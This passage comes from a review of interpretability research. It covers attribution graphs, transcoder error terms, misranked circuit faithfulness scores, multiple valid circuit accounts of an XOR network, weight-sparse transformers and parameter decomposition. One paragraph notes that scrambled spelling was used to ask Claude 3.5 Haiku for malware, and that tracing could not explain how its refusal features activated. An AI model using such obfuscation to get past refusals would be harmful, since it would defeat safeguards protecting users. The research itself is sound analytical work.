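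Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests and found that, one layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). But the mismatch grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the change could be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries predicted the size less accurately, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The traced influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first feature. The account is therefore more reliable for identifying important features than for estimating the size of their effects.

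Another measure is the share of influence in the traced graph that bypasses the error nodes. For the 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted paths from the input to the output passed only through features, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. Tracing can work much less well on unusual prompts. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

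Even the explained part is usually too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence. In one example, where the model completes an acronym, they could cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27, but this lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. With the researchers' default setting, the graph kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70.

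Holding the attention weights fixed can leave the most interesting step out of the explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because "Sally" came straight after "Aunt" the first time.

### What the remainder contains

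Joshua Engels and colleagues found that much of the unexplained remainder is predictable, so leaving it out may do more harm than leaving out random noise would. Shi and colleagues report that a linear formula could predict the remainder from the activations that the dictionary was trained to copy, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. The remainder's size was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Dictionaries of different sizes also tended to fail on the same tokens.

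This shows that the errors are systematic, but not that the remainder contains undiscovered features. A copy that was always 10% too small would leave a perfectly predictable remainder with nothing new in it. Engels and colleagues think the autoencoder's remainder is a mixture of features the dictionary hasn't learned, activity too dense for a sparse dictionary to represent, and errors that the autoencoder introduces.

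Larger dictionaries reduce the remainder only slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation with the curve

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. It gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The limit comes from extending the curve beyond the sizes that anyone measured, and a different kind of dictionary might do better.

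The amount of variation in the remainder is a poor guide to its importance. Samuel Marks and colleagues used sparse features to build circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, whereas around 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced the model's performance, so the interpretable circuit depended on uninterpreted activity.

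In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues also review, researchers divided a language model's representations of concepts into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a large one with the rest. They swapped these components between two concepts while the model was generating examples of a category. Swapping the small component put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large one. A dictionary could therefore in principle reproduce more than 90% of the variance in a layer and still miss most of what affects the output.

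### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Comparing a proposed circuit with the whole network also involves approximation. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit, so the parts inside it receive inputs they might never get in normal use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and investigates whether it could give the worse of two circuits the better faithfulness score.

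Their main faithfulness score was based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the full model gives to answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and a smaller divergence means a better score. They also measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, including when the model was wrong. (One task, about years, instead counted how often the answer made sense.) They called a pair of equally sized circuits misranked if the KL score preferred the one that did worse on the new prompts.

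Geng and colleagues ran four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, using 30 random seeds for each combination, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. When they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. The preferred circuit was usually only slightly worse, by an average of one or two percentage points. When they replaced activations with zero instead, the misranking rate for the method that had previously had the lowest rate rose to 42.9%, with an average loss of almost 12 points. Two other faithfulness scores had similar problems.

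The KL score is reasonable in some of these cases of disagreement. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 chooses the wrong answer but has a divergence of only 0.0008. Another circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 chooses the right answer but has a divergence of 1.57. The first circuit arguably describes the model better. The test on new prompts also ablates everything outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly show how the circuit behaves inside the intact model.

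A second experiment gives better evidence that the context matters. Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the higher-ranked circuit was at least half a percentage point worse. They restored some of the signals outside each circuit to their values in the intact model, without changing the circuits themselves. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a restoration that made the KL score rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

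They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and needed only one to succeed, so the significance of the 96 depends partly on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. But the results show that a few signals from outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful, so a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and whatever replaced the rest of the network.

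### Many accounts of one network

Several incompatible accounts may fit even if every score is perfect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network small enough for researchers to try every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Working top-down, they took two formulas for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 such mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

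The top-down search tried only two formulas, so these totals aren't a fair comparison of the two directions. In a larger experiment, the researchers tested many formulas and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of bottom-up accounts rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of top-down accounts from 8 to 3,700. Interventions on intermediate values therefore seem to rule out many accounts that merely match a circuit's output and the activations of its neurons. But fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one top-down account, and none had exactly one bottom-up account.

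Many of the accounts may differ in unimportant ways, such as whether a circuit includes a neuron that does almost nothing. The two formulas conflict more seriously, because they describe the network as computing different things on the way to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues note that physics also has rival formulations with the same predictions, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

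It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, which have far too many circuits to list. Networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer accounts, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

Top-down and bottom-up analysis tend to fail in different ways. A top-down search needs someone to think of the right algorithm, and it can find a variable that the network doesn't use, such as the carry worth three. Bottom-up analysis can discover things that nobody proposed, like the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, but its results depend on the choice of units and leave part of the computation unexplained. It makes sense to form a hypothesis from the parts and then test it with interventions on new inputs, as *On the Biology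 of a Large Language Model* does with the journal references.

### Making the parts fit better

Researchers can also try to train networks whose parts are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks with Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

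One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. A programmer might describe the task in much the same way.

Algorithms in models with sparse weights can still be approximate. To determine how many brackets should close a list, the model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, and the researchers used this to predict which inputs would cause errors. The description "it counts brackets" is therefore only approximately true, but the circuit is clear enough to explain when that description fails.

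The main drawback of the sparse models is that they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary, dense models of similar ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An account of a sparse model doesn't automatically apply to the dense models people use. The researchers trained some sparse models to correspond to existing dense ones, but described the results as preliminary.

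Parameter decomposition instead works on an existing network and splits its weights, not its activations, into components. The simplest components read one direction in a layer's input and write one direction to its output. A weight matrix can then be written as

$$W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots,$$

where each $v_i$ is a direction that a component reads and each $u_i$ is one that it writes. Since the components are meant to add up to the original weights, keeping them all should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The approximation enters when the analyst says that only a few of them matter for a given input.

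*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers split about 28 million of these parameters into 38,912 components. Shi and colleagues report that the number of active components stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers started with anything from half to four times that total of 38,912. With transcoders, the number of active features grew with the size of the dictionary. The components therefore seem to depend less on how many units the analyst chooses than transcoder features do. They can also cover computations that several attention heads share.

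If some components don't matter for an input, removing any combination of them should not change the output. The method trains for this by searching for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. After about 20 steps of such a search, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. If the original model had been certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that token a probability of about 44%. At 40.2, the probability would be practically zero.

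A search like this looks for the worst case, and randomly chosen removals could be much less harmful. But the result means that "unimportant" doesn't yet have the strong meaning the method is meant to give it. Each component also lies within a single weight matrix, so researchers still have to group components into larger mechanisms. Their current way of grouping misses circuits that connect different positions in a text.

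The method has so far been applied only to models of up to about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its developers suggest that one decomposition could eventually provide descriptions at several levels of detail. A short description would include only the most important components, and longer ones would add more until they recovered the model's full performance.
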